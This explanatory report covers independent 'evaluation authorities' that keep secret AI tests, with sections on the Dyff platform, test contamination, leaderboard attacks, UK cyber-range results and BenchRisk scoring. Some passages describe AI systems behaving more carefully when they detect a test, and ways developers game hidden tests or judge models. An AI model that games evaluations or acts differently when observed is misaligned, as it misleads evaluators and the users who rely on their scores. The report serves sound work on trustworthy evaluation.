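# Evaluation authorities: independent bodies that keep long-lived safety assessments of AI systems

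## What an evaluation authority is and where the idea came from

An evaluation authority is an independent body that keeps a protected set of tests for one class of AI systems, such as chatbots or résumé screeners. Over a period of years, it runs those tests on each new system and version and publishes the results. Machine-learning researchers Sean McGregor and Jesse Hostetler proposed such bodies in *Data-Centric Governance* (2023), and a working prototype followed in 2024. The idea responds to a weakness in AI audits, in which outsiders closely examine one system or company. An audit takes months of skilled work, and its findings usually describe only one version of one system.

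IQT Labs audited three AI tools between June 2021 and January 2023. It is part of IQT, a not-for-profit investor that serves the US national security community. Brennen's *Five Key Lessons for Auditing AI* describes the three tools as a deepfake detector called FakeFinder, a language model called RoBERTa, and SkyScan, which collects and labels pictures of aircraft. The auditors checked each tool for ethical problems, bias, security holes and difficulties for its users. According to IQT Labs, the RoBERTa audit alone took several months and eight people.

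IQT Labs (2022) reported two security flaws in Jupyter, software through which people often run such models. It also reported a tendency in RoBERTa to attach negative sentiment to rare names, and a backdoor based on a word fragment from Saisiyat, a language of Taiwan. People downloaded the four RoBERTa variants in the audit about 27 million times in one month of 2023. Yet a buyer choosing among rival models for the same job would have had to start again. Chadda, McGregor and colleagues (2024) complain in *AI Evaluation Authorities* that auditors typically do the work once and then discard it.

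Auditors now have even less time. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) puts the average gap between model releases at the leading labs at about two months, so an audit as long as RoBERTa's could easily end after the next model had shipped. Even a quick audit can go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) warns that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers adjust the model and the software around it, and users change how they use it.

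### The 2023 proposal

McGregor and Hostetler began from engineering. They wanted developers to restate each requirement on an AI system as a dataset and a scoring procedure. For example, a résumé screener might be required to treat demographic groups fairly. Someone first defines "fairly" as statistically equal error rates for each group, then gathers test applications sorted by group. A computer can then check every new version for fairness as routinely as for accuracy.

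The people who build the screener must never see those applications, because even honest engineers gradually come to favour whatever raises the score. That separation is hard to keep inside a company, because a firm in a hurry to capture a market will press its own testers to approve the product early. McGregor and Hostetler therefore wanted to move testing outside the company, to "independent entities that perform data-driven evaluations as a service" and that take responsibility for the test data.

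Plenty of industries have conflicts of interest like this one. AI is a harder case, in their account, because a developer can easily beat a public test. A carmaker that knows every detail of a properly constructed crash test still has to build a car that protects the dummy. An AI developer who has the test questions can train on them, and the system will then score well whether or not it has improved. Publishing an AI test therefore destroys its value, even though publication normally makes a test more trustworthy by letting anyone repeat it. So someone has to keep the test private, and outsiders have to be able to trust that keeper without inspecting what it holds.

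A test can mislead even when nobody cheats. IQT Labs made this point with Clever Hans, a horse that drew crowds in 1904 by stamping out the answers to sums. The owner unknowingly changed his body language when the stamping reached the right number, and the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed in 1907 that the horse was responding to that cue.

FakeFinder is a software example of the same pattern. Its component models had ranked at the top of a public contest with more than 35,000 entries, but many of them missed deepfakes that weren't face swaps. Brennen reports that every labelled fake in the contest's training videos was a face swap, with one person's face laid over another's body.

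McGregor and Hostetler's strongest evidence for testing on withheld data came from the contest, Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, launched in 2019. On videos that Facebook had filmed and altered in-house, the leading entry was right about 83 percent of the time. On videos from the platform's real users, it was right about 57 percent of the time and fell to 905th place, while an entry that had ranked fourth came first with about 65 percent. The first ranking was therefore a poor guide to choosing a detector. McGregor and Hostetler regard such contests, in which the organisers score entries on private data, as a forerunner of evaluation authorities, which would have to keep operating rather than close as a contest does.

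They looked to electrical goods for a model of a lasting institution. The "UL" in "UL Listed" on the bottom of a power adapter stands for Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested electrical products since 1894, and the mark spares buyers from testing the adapter themselves. (By 2024 both men were working at UL's Digital Safety Research Institute.) Buyers of AI systems have a similar problem, but keeping a result current is much easier with adapters. UL Solutions' *FUStart Presentation June 2023* (2023) describes how the company's engineers visit factories, normally unannounced, to check whether certified products still comply. The manufacturer doesn't alter an adapter once it is in a customer's home, whereas the supplier of an AI system can alter it overnight for every customer at once.

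McGregor and Hostetler use a parable to explain why a company would agree to this. Two firms have résumé screeners that are fairer than any human recruiter, but they cannot sell them because nobody believes their figures. Both hire auditors. One firm pays its auditor a small premium to keep testing the whole market, and the industry settles on that test. The other firm loses out because nobody can compare its figures with anyone else's. The parable has no data behind it, and the winning firm chooses and pays its own auditor, which is a questionable basis for trust.

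The argument about cost is stronger. IQT Labs divides an audit into working out what might go wrong, which takes human judgment, and measuring how often it does, which a computer can repeat on the next product using the same code and data. The marginal cost of later evaluations could then be "effectively zero". That is plausible for running the tests, but it leaves out their upkeep. McGregor and Hostetler themselves say that a tester must keep collecting new data as the world changes. For instance, a test for a phone's image-recognition app needs new pictures whenever a major manufacturer releases a new phone.

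### How it differs from an audit, a benchmark, a regulator and a certifier

The proposers have used "evaluation authority" in two senses. In the 2023 text, it means an organisation. A year later, Chadda and colleagues formally defined it as "a programmatic and secured instantiation of one or more tests", which a trusted organisation maintains in order to set safety standards or scores. Under that definition, the authority is the secured test suite rather than the organisation that maintains it. This report uses the term for the organisation because, although software can hide test data, people have to decide that a test has gone stale or turn down a developer who wants a better result.

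Bogen (2025) found in *Assessing AI* that people often use the related terms "auditing", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, and she advises asking what each exercise is for.

Auditors can investigate whatever they suspect might be wrong. IQT Labs found the flaws in Jupyter this way, and no test of RoBERTa's answers would have revealed them. Brundage and colleagues, including McGregor, want auditors of the leading AI companies to examine information security, computing hardware and management decisions as well as the models. An evaluation authority has a narrower job. It repeatedly gives the same test to every system in a class so that buyers can compare the results. It depends on audits or reports of harm, because someone has to discover a problem before anyone can write a test for it.

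A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Researchers usually publish one so that others can try to do better on it, and Chadda and colleagues use that purpose to distinguish benchmarks from evaluation authorities. Developers use benchmarks to improve systems, whereas an evaluation authority runs its tests to find out how a system behaves. Both could use identical items, and the difference would be who can see them.

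That distinction has since become less clear. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) redefines a benchmark as something that users consult when making decisions, whereas under an older definition researchers used it to compare methods. The paper also credits AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, for restricting how freely developers can run it. A benchmark that informs users' decisions, limits developers' access and is run by a body they do not control is close to being an evaluation authority's test.

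An evaluation authority can only report its findings, unlike a regulator, which can forbid a product or punish its maker. Kalkar and colleagues draw this boundary for "independent verification organizations", which are officially approved evaluators. California and Connecticut both passed laws for such organizations in 2026. Kalkar and colleagues call findings "evidence, not verdicts" and leave it to regulators, courts, insurers and buyers to act on them. They also want the people who write a standard to be separate from the people who test against it.

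The early texts on evaluation authorities separate these roles less clearly. IQT Labs imagined one body that would both set standards and enforce performance requirements, and Chadda and colleagues wrote of a "release gate" for new models. The later division of labour looks safer, because nobody can correct a body that tests models, sets the pass mark and controls their release.

A certifier compares a product with a written standard and grants or refuses a mark. This requires a passing threshold, and Chadda and colleagues concede that for most of the problems people worry about in AI, it is hard to defend any particular threshold as good enough. Their prototype showed how several models compared and left the choice to the reader. An evaluation authority therefore publishes an assessment, which is a dated statement of what the evaluator found about a named system and version. The useful part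 is its estimates of how often something goes wrong and how much it matters when it does.

### Hazards and incidents

Suppose a pharmacy's website has a chatbot that occasionally gives the adult dose when asked about a child's medicine. That tendency is a hazard, a behaviour or property of a system that could lead to harm. The hazard exists even when no parent asks. If a parent follows the advice and the child falls ill, that is an incident. It is also an incident if the parent reads the label just before giving the wrong dose and stops.

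Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether near misses count. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* uses "AI incident" for events that led to actual harm and "AI hazard" for events that could plausibly have led to harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes any "alleged harm or near harm event". *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares this wording with the OECD's. According to the Digital Safety Research Institute, McGregor helped to develop the database and also sat on the OECD working group.

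*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that the definition of an incident affects what people monitor and report, and increasingly who is liable. This report uses the database's broader sense of "incident". It uses "hazard" to mean a standing property of the system, rather than an event as the OECD does, because an evaluator can test for a property before anything has happened.

Prevalence is the share of a given kind of use in which the hazard appears. If the chatbot gives the adult dose in 5 out of 10,000 questions about children's medicines, the prevalence is 1 in 2,000 among such questions. If only one conversation in a hundred contains such a question, the prevalence among all conversations is 1 in 200,000. Both figures are correct, but a company selling the chatbot would probably prefer to publish the smaller one. Readers can't interpret either figure properly unless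 the publisher says what it is a share of.

Severity is how bad the harm would be if the hazard led to it. An adult dose could put a small child in hospital, which is far more severe than a wasted walk caused by a wrong closing time. The OECD treats risk as a function of probability and severity, so a rare hazard can deserve more attention than a common one. Brennen adds that nobody can judge how serious an error is without knowing what the system is for. IQT Labs imagined an intelligence analyst using RoBERTa to find the names of people and organisations in a large set of documents, where one missed name might compromise an entire assessment.

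An evaluation authority for pharmacy chatbots would have to decide several things before anyone should rely on its figures. It would have to choose which hazards to test for, how to keep its questions from the developers, how to get from a few thousand test questions to an estimate for millions of real conversations, and how to rate the harm. It would also have to decide which published figures to revise when a new version comes out or doctors change the recommended dose. It would need to know how much of the system it may see and whether it may look at real conversations. Someone would have to vouch for its competence and independence, and someone would have to pay for it, preferably not the pharmacy on terms that the pharmacy sets.

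## How one audit was turned into a reusable test

The prototype Chadda and colleagues published in March 2024 reuses one part of the RoBERTa audit. IQT Labs had checked whether a multilingual version of RoBERTa was biased when identifying characters in novels such as *The Great Gatsby* and *Dracula*. In this task, called named entity recognition, a program marks the names in a text and labels what each one refers to. In "Amina flew Kenya Airways to Nairobi on Friday", it should mark a person, a company, a place and a date.

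A program like this is usually one step inside a larger product, such as a search engine or a network security tool. When the product fails, outsiders rarely know which step went wrong. That makes it hard to connect a test of name recognition with real-world harm, as Chadda and colleagues tried to do with three Facebook cases from the AI Incident Database.

### Three Facebook incidents

In March 2020 Facebook blocked legitimate news posts about COVID-19 (incident 317). Its moderation software also flagged the name of Plymouth Hoe, a British landmark, as offensive (incident 363) and failed to flag propaganda about the terrorist organisation al-Shabaab in Arabic, Somali and Kiswahili (incident 392).

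Chadda and colleagues infer that name recognition probably failed in all three cases. In the COVID-19 case, they suggest, the software may not have recognised *Business Insider* and *The Atlantic* as well-known news sources. They label these causes "speculated" and acknowledge that nobody can locate the faults without inside knowledge of Facebook's systems.

The public record of that case suggests a different cause. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 317* is based on a single press report, which attributes the problem to an apparent bug in a spam filter. The South China Morning Post's *Facebook says bug in anti-spam system mistook legitimate news stories* quotes Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice-president of integrity. He said a system that removes links to abusive websites had wrongly taken down posts on all topics. A link filter can make that kind of error without processing names at all.

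Chadda and colleagues suggest that either the program failed to recognise Plymouth Hoe as a landmark or a keyword filter overrode it. If the filter caused the error, a better name recogniser would have made no difference. The al-Shabaab case fits their theory best, because a program that is weak in Somali could easily miss the name of an organisation. Even there, Facebook's software might have recognised the name but failed to identify the post as propaganda.

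### Inside the prototype

The prototype runs on Dyff, an open-source platform for testing AI systems. A developer submits a system, which can be either a model from the public repository Hugging Face or a closed model that the developer has packaged with the code needed to run it. Dyff then feeds the protected data to the model on the evaluation authority's infrastructure, where the developer cannot see the questions. It combines the raw answers into overall results, and only those results leave the platform.

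Chadda and colleagues divide the software into three layers:

- The developer layer takes in the system under test. Developers can choose tests that the authority already holds or write their own.
- The auditor layer is where someone writes a test and pairs it with a protected dataset. The software spreads the work over many machines so that even a large test finishes in a reasonable time.
- The reporting layer turns the results into a dated document with charts and an explanation of how to read them. If the model changes, the authority can issue a new report and still compare the old model with the new one.

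Because of this secrecy, a developer might learn that its model misses many more Somali names than English ones, but not which names it missed. Chadda and colleagues accept that overall results can hide particular failures, but they hope that a developer who cannot patch individual answers will fix the underlying weakness.

### What the prototype measured

"Bias" is too vague for a computer to measure, so Chadda and colleagues chose one narrow form of it. Their test compares how well a model finds people's names common in one language with how well it finds those common in another. Suppose a model finds 95 of 100 names common in English but only 80 of 100 common in Somali. The test is meant to expose gaps like this one, of 15 percentage points.

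They ran it on three models from Hugging Face, versions of XLM-RoBERTa, BERT and CamemBERT that other people had already adapted for name recognition, and produced a report comparing them side by side. The paper's discussion gives no scores and doesn't say which model did best, so it is better evidence that the software works than of how the models differ.

The test also covers only the names of people, whereas the three Facebook incidents concerned news outlets, a landmark and an organisation. A model could score perfectly and still miss al-Shabaab. Chadda and colleagues say in their abstract that the study illustrates how such incidents "can be prevented", but preventing them would take further tests that the team had not yet built.

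To show that Dyff could handle other kinds of AI, they also tested image classifiers, programs that identify what is in a picture. They gave deliberately corrupted images to six versions of a network called ResNet, which differed in depth (the number of processing layers). They imagined a buyer looking for the smallest version that could still cope with the corruption. Their graph shows how each version's performance falls as the images become more blurred, but they do not say which one the buyer should choose.

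All nine models came from public sources, so the published demonstration left out the hardest case, a company with a secret model and a commercial reason to beat the test. In 2023 slides, Chadda and colleagues pitched the idea as "Consumer Reports" for AI models and said they were working to add proprietary models.

Chadda and colleagues set no pass mark in their report on the three language models. They also recommended none of the models, because they could not know what a reader needed one for. A 15-point gap might hardly matter to someone indexing English novels but could be disastrous for a company moderating posts in East Africa.

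They hoped that comparisons would push companies to compete on safety, much as ImageNet, a public collection of labelled pictures, had spurred progress in image recognition. The analogy is awkward because researchers made progress on ImageNet by building systems to score well on it, which is what an evaluation authority tries to stop developers doing with its tests. Even the top-ranked model may also be unfit for the job.

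### From incident to test

After an AI incident, a company usually fixes the system and releases it again. Chadda and colleagues complain that the company may add data from the incident to the next round of training but rarely uses that data to assess later versions. Nobody can then be sure that the problem is gone or that it won't return in a later version.

Chadda and colleagues propose turning an incident such as the al-Shabaab case into a permanent test. The team repairing the software would collect posts it should have flagged, choose a method for scoring its answers, and upload both to the evaluation authority. The first run would show how bad the failure was. The same test would then be run on every later version, and could be run on rival products. Chadda and colleagues compare this with aviation, where Airbus may not withhold critical safety data from Boeing after a crash.

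The flaw in this plan is that the repair team works for Facebook, so Facebook would already have the questions. The test would still be new to other companies, but Facebook could train on it, deliberately or not. Dyff's infrastructure can keep data from leaking out of the platform, but Facebook would have had the data before uploading it. An evaluation authority would need to gather a fresh set of similar posts itself, or at least get them from people who had no part in building the system.

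Buyers could also use the tests before anything has gone wrong. A company choosing a model to moderate posts in Arabic, Somali and Kiswahili would pick the relevant tests, or write new ones, run every candidate through them, and choose the model with the best results for its purpose. Secrecy is less of a problem here, because a buyer who writes a test has little reason to help any candidate cheat. Chadda and colleagues add that a developer could submit a newly trained model and use the results as public evidence that the developer had taken care.

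### What the next evaluation costs

Chadda and colleagues don't say what their evaluations cost, but IQT Labs' claim that later ones would cost almost nothing is believable for models that recognize names. These models are small, they all do the same job, and a computer can check their answers against a list of names.

A general-purpose chatbot is harder to test. It can answer a question about a child's medicine correctly in thousands of wordings, so a person or another AI model has to judge each answer, and someone has to check those judgments. UL Research Institutes' *Digital Safety* still lists ways of verifying chatbots' answers among its areas of research. A chatbot also has many uses, so an authority that wanted to cover pharmacies, schools and law firms would need experts to write and maintain separate tests for each.

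Costs rise again with AI agents, which carry out tasks such as sending emails or editing files. An evaluator has to build a realistic copy of the agent's work environment, reset it after every run, and repeat each task because the agent may do it differently each time. If a test had 200 tasks, each run ten times at $20 of computing per run, testing one version would cost $40,000, not counting the cost of reviewing what the agent did. With a new version every two months, testing that one product would cost $240,000 a year.

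Many products also depend on outside services. The Digital Safety Research Institute's *Example Submission for the SAFE*, a guide for entrants to a contest held on Dyff, requires them to package every file their system needs, because the system will run without internet access. This is easy enough for an image detector, but a chatbot that searches the web would behave differently offline. The evaluator would have to supply an imitation of the web and keep it current.

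Secrecy makes an evaluation harder to run when neither side will hand over its material. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Safety Institute, the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. They put a model and a set of biology questions into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts data even while working on it. After setup, the evaluation took less than two hours. But the trial used GPT-2, an old, public model, and only five rows of test data.

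Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, went further and tested a proprietary Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on private questions. They reported that encryption added less than 5 percent to the computing needed. The human work probably costs more. Each side has to verify the enclave's software and approve the other's code before anything runs, and one of them has to pay for the machine.

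An evaluation authority for chatbots or agents should therefore budget for a substantial bill with every new version.

### What became of Dyff

Work on Dyff began before the prototype. According to the Digital Safety Research Institute's *About Us*, Hostetler spent a year developing it at Alignment Labs, an AI-testing start-up he co-founded, then joined the institute in 2023 and led Dyff's development there.

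The platform has kept the prototype's basic design. Dyff's developers say in its entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* that systems run inside the platform and that the test data never leaves it. Dyff also stores each system with its settings under a permanent identifier, so a body that has to defend its results years later can rerun an old test on exactly the same version.

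Dyff was in use in 2025 and 2026. The Digital Safety Research Institute used it to run a contest in detecting edited images. Entrants practiced on a public dataset, and the institute then scored their entries on private ones. The detectors had to distinguish untouched images from fully synthetic ones and from partly altered ones, whether or not the changes were made with AI. They could also mark the altered area. Politecnico di Milano's *ISPL-Realynx Ranks First Across All Tasks in SAFE 2026 Image Forensics Challenge* (2026) reported in March that the university's team had come first in every task.

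Outside developers have submitted their own systems to Dyff and accepted results from data they could not see, which is an advance on the 2024 demonstration. But they did so in a contest, the format that McGregor and Hostetler had treated as a forerunner of evaluation authorities. The entrants were volunteers who wanted a ranking, and nobody had to submit the next version of a commercial product.

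Dyff's developers were still releasing updates in July 2026, but they don't present it as a finished service. UL Research Institutes' *dyff package*, which users install to work with the platform, carries a warning that only active collaborators on the research project should use it. The OECD's catalogue lists no examples of other organisations using Dyff.

McGregor has since moved to the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and he took part in the Gemini pilot, which used OpenMined's software. The pilot differs from Dyff mainly in who has to trust whom. On Dyff, a developer uploads its system to a platform that the evaluator runs. This protects the questions, but the developer has to trust the evaluator with the model, and few leading AI companies are likely to accept that. Trask and colleagues knew of no case in which an outside evaluator had received an unencrypted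 copy of a leading model to keep a test secret.

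## Keeping tests secret, valid and up to date

Dyff can keep an evaluation authority's questions on the platform, but a test can become useless even if no outsider reads them. A developer can learn about hidden questions from its own scores. Models can improve until they all get full marks, and people can start using a product in ways the questions never covered. A model might also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

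### How a test stops working

Contamination, the presence of test items in a system's training data, is the most familiar problem. A system's score on a contaminated test partly reflects what it has memorized. MLCommons, the group behind the AILuminate safety benchmark, points out that contamination can happen without dishonesty. Many developers forbid training on test data, but their training sets are now so large that they struggle to keep it out.

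McGregor and Hostetler connect the problem to Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a ..." Their example is a filter that scores online comments for abuse. It rated a comment containing the word "idiot" as 84 percent likely to be toxic, but only 20 percent when the writer spelled it "idiiot". A developer who knew which misspellings were in the test could fix just those and score well, while abusive users moved on to new ones. Telling the developer only that the filter must cope with misspellings would require them to solve the general problem.

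Developers still need something to practise on. McGregor and Hostetler suggest an "evaluation proxy", a practice set built from the same written requirements as the real test but without copying its data. For instance, the practice questions might be synthetic while the real ones come from customers.

Scores can also leak information about a private test. The yearly ImageNet contest scored picture-labelling programs on private data. In 2015 one team used several sham accounts to query the test repeatedly and tuned its model to the results, so the model's score no longer showed how well it would label new pictures. The organisers banned the researchers.

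Many honest entrants can wear out a test in the same way. ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles meant to measure how efficiently a program learns new skills, and contests have used its private version since 2019. Entrants ran about 10,000 evaluations on that version over four years. According to McGregor and colleagues, ARC-AGI's creators now suspect that programs have become fitted to those particular puzzles. By 2020, programs had between them solved 49 percent of the puzzles. The top three entries in 2024 averaged 44.5 percent, so they may have solved few puzzles that earlier programs had not.

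The Deepfake Detection Challenge went wrong for a different reason, which was that Facebook's own videos were too unlike what people actually posted. The entry that did best on Facebook's videos came 905th on those of real users. McGregor and Hostetler note that every entry did worse on the users' videos, although the users had not made them to evade detection. Later analysis found that the detectors also raised false alarms about people with skin conditions such as vitiligo. Keeping Facebook's videos secret could not have prevented any of this, so an evaluation authority has to draw its questions from real use.

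Even fresh, realistic questions can give misleading results if the system can tell that it is being tested. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars that detected emissions tests and cut pollution while they lasted. A language model could pick up on signs of a test without anyone programming it to. Test questions are often tidier than real ones, and thousands on one subject may arrive from a single account. Agreements that let evaluators send harmful prompts could add another cue, because the developer knows which account is theirs.

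If a pharmacy chatbot took special care over questions that looked artificial, its test score would be better than its record with real customers. New questions would not help if they looked just as artificial. The evaluator could put its questions inside ordinary-looking conversations, with typing errors and changes of subject, and compare the answers with those that customers received. If the chatbot was consistently more careful during the test, the evaluator should not publish the score as an estimate of everyday behaviour.

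### The UK cyber ranges

A secret test can also become too easy as the systems taking it improve. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, measures models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In one of them, The Last Ones, taking over a company's network requires 32 steps, which AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates would take a person 20 hours.

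In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish The Last Ones, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. The model got stuck on a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial equipment. AISI later found that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

AISI had warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. Its next range, Zero Energy, was much harder. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the designers planted no route into the network. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps.

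AI models solved the Zero Energy range the first time AISI used it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so on all 11 runs that finished. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the products the public uses. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

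The range still has some uses. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, so AISI can use Zero Energy to check whether a cheaper or less capable model has reached the same level. Success rates no longer separate the two Astra models, but GPT-6.2 Astra was faster, taking a median of 15.4 hours against 42.6 for GPT-6 Astra. An evaluator can therefore use a beaten test a little longer by measuring time or cost. It would be unwise to rely on that for long, and an authority that tests for dangerous abilities should start building its next test before it uses the current one.

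Full marks are harder to interpret for everyday hazards. If every pharmacy chatbot passes, the companies may have fixed the problem, or the questions may have become too easy. The evaluator needs harder questions to find out which.

### Limiting what scores give away

Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning contests, limits how often people can submit entries and, to some extent, how many decimal places they see in their scores. Blum and Hardt showed in *The Ladder* (2015) how an entrant could still exploit the scores.

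An entrant who knows nothing about a subject can still beat chance on a hidden test. Suppose the test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions, and the entrant submits many answer sheets filled in at random. Each sheet gets about half the answers right, but some score slightly above half by luck. If the entrant keeps those sheets and answers each question the way most of them did, the combined sheet will usually score well above 50 percent.

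Blum and Hardt simulated this attack with 12,000 hidden answers, 4,000 of which counted towards the public ranking. Kaggle's scoring method gave the combined sheet a public score much better than chance, but the sheet did no better than chance on the other 8,000 answers.

Coarser scores make the attack harder. Blum and Hardt proved that it works when scores are accurate to within about 1/√n, where n is the number of questions, which is about 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 questions. Kaggle rounded scores to a thousandth of a point. An evaluation authority could round to the nearest five points or publish a few broad grades, as AILuminate does, but buyers would then miss small differences between systems.

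The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's own remedy, reports a new score only when it is clearly better than the entrant's previous best. The organiser first chooses a step size, η. Let R be the lowest error rate published so far, and e the new entry's error rate on the hidden test:

- If e < R − η, publish e, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. This becomes the new R.
- Otherwise, publish R again.

Suppose a developer submits five versions of a chatbot and η is 2 percentage points.

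| Version | Error on hidden test | Must be below | Published error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.7% | no limit | 20% |
| 2 | 19.1% | 18% | 20% |
| 3 | 17.6% | 18% | 18% |
| 4 | 18.3% | 16% | 18% |
| 5 | 15.2% | 16% | 16% |

Version 2 makes fewer mistakes than version 1, but the developer doesn't find out, because the improvement could be luck. The published figure moves in steps of 2 points, so it can improve only about 50 times, however many versions the developer submits.

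This makes a large difference with many submissions. In the attack on Kaggle's method, the error in the published score grows at least in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions. With the Ladder, the worst possible error grows only as the cube root of log(k)/n. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies the first quantity by 10 and the second by about 1.26.

Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 submissions to a real Kaggle contest on photo quality. The ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's, and the few changes in the top ten were not statistically significant. Because the entrants had hardly overfitted, this result shows mainly that the Ladder does little harm to honest competitors. The proof and the simulated attack provide the evidence that it stops dishonest ones.

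Sham accounts weaken the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy rises in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. If a developer held ten accounts, the organiser would need roughly ten times as many questions. An evaluation authority that deals with a few dozen known companies can check identities more easily than the organiser of a public contest can.

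A more serious drawback for an evaluation authority is that the Ladder doesn't show when a system gets worse. In the table, version 4 was worse than version 3, but the published figure stayed the same. That is fine in a contest, where only the best entry counts, but a parent using the pharmacy chatbot would want to know that last night's update had made it worse. The authority could use the Ladder to give developers feedback between official tests, and use a separate set of questions for the figures it publishes.

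Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, offer a method that can report bad news. It uses a practice set, which the developer can see, and a hidden set, which the evaluator keeps. Each time the developer asks about a version, the evaluator's software compares the error rates on the two sets:

- If they differ by less than a threshold, such as one percentage point, the developer gets back the practice figure, which it already knew.
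- If they differ by more, the developer gets the hidden figure with a little random noise added, and the software deducts one from a fixed budget.
- When the budget runs out, the software stops answering.

The software also adds noise to the threshold, so that no single hidden question has much effect on the replies. If a chatbot gets 6 percent of the practice questions wrong and 6.4 percent of the hidden ones, the software reports 6 percent to the developer. If the figures are 3 percent and 7 percent, it might report 7.2 percent, and the budget falls from 20 to 19.

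Developers whose practice results match their results on the hidden set can ask many times without exposing much of it, because each confirmation reveals almost nothing. Dwork and colleagues proved that the number of safe queries can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, provided that the number of corrections grows more slowly than the square of that size. The proof also works if the figure being checked comes from somewhere other than a practice set, so a company could state its own error rate and the evaluation authority would confirm or correct it.

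The guarantee covers only the kinds of questions in the hidden set. If parents start asking about a new medicine, the figure can be out of date even if it is statistically sound.

### How BenchRisk rates a test

McGregor and colleagues tried to measure how well benchmarks guard against problems like these. Their system, BenchRisk, published in October 2025, draws on the public documentation of 26 language-model benchmarks. They listed 57 failure modes (ways a benchmark could mislead people who rely on it) and 196 mitigations. BenchRisk gives each benchmark separate scores for comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity.

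Many benchmarks use a model to judge answers. A developer who obtains this model can build it into the product and block every answer it would mark as unsafe, which would give the product a perfect safety score. An evaluation authority may therefore need to keep its scoring software secret as well as its questions.

To calculate a score, BenchRisk gives every failure mode a severity between 0 and 1 and assumes at first that it is certain to happen, with a likelihood of 1. Risk is severity multiplied by likelihood. Each mitigation that the benchmark has adopted removes a fraction of the severity, the likelihood or both. For a single mitigation, the points gained are:

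points = s − s(1 − mₛ)(1 − mₗ)

Here s is the starting severity, and mₛ and mₗ are the fractions by which the mitigation reduces severity and likelihood. Two mitigations that each halve the likelihood leave a quarter of it. BenchRisk adds up the points for all the failure modes in a category and converts the total to a scale on which 100 means the benchmark has dealt with every known risk.

For example, letting developers run a test as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. AILuminate restricts this, which lowers the likelihood from 1 to 0.3 and leaves the severity unchanged. The risk falls from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so AILuminate gains 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a public test of common-sense reasoning, has no such restriction and gains nothing.

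Most benchmarks scored very low on longevity. MLCommons reports a median of 5 out of 100, although the median of the published scores is 5.5. AILuminate scored 75 and the private version of ARC-AGI scored 52, but no other benchmark scored above 28. McGregor and colleagues attribute the low scores largely to the benchmarks' purpose. Academics created most of them and had good reason to publish the data so that others could repeat their experiments.

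The scores depend heavily on judgment. Five of the co-authors separately assessed BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, and all gave the same answer on 117 of the 196 mitigations. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.53, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. McGregor and colleagues call that moderate. They also accept what benchmark organisations say about their own practices without asking for evidence.

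BenchRisk isn't independent of the bodies it favours, either. Its first author, McGregor, co-wrote the 2023 proposal for evaluation authorities, and he and his colleagues thank Hostetler for comments in the acknowledgments. BenchRisk also shares authors with AILuminate, and its list of failure modes began as problems that people noticed while building AILuminate and its predecessor, so it would be surprising if AILuminate did badly. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour the benchmarks they assessed first. But BBQ also shares an author with BenchRisk and got 0 for longevity, so shared authorship did not guarantee a good result.

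A longevity score reflects the precautions taken to protect a test, and a score of 75 doesn't predict how many years the test will last. A cyber range could score well for secrecy and still be beaten on its first day, as Zero Energy was. McGregor and colleagues looked for a link between their scores and how quickly models had caught up with people on seven benchmarks, but they considered the sample far too small to support a conclusion.

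### Replacing the questions

AILuminate's first full version has 24,000 human-written prompts in 12 hazard categories. MLCommons keeps some in reserve to replace those that stop being useful. In 2026 it began building a system to replace prompts continuously, based on how well each one is working rather than on a fixed timetable. A prompt might be replaced because every model now handles it safely, or because its results duplicate those of another prompt.

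To spot these prompts, MLCommons plans to use item response theory, a method from exams such as the SAT. Its basic formula gives the probability P that a system passes a particular item:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

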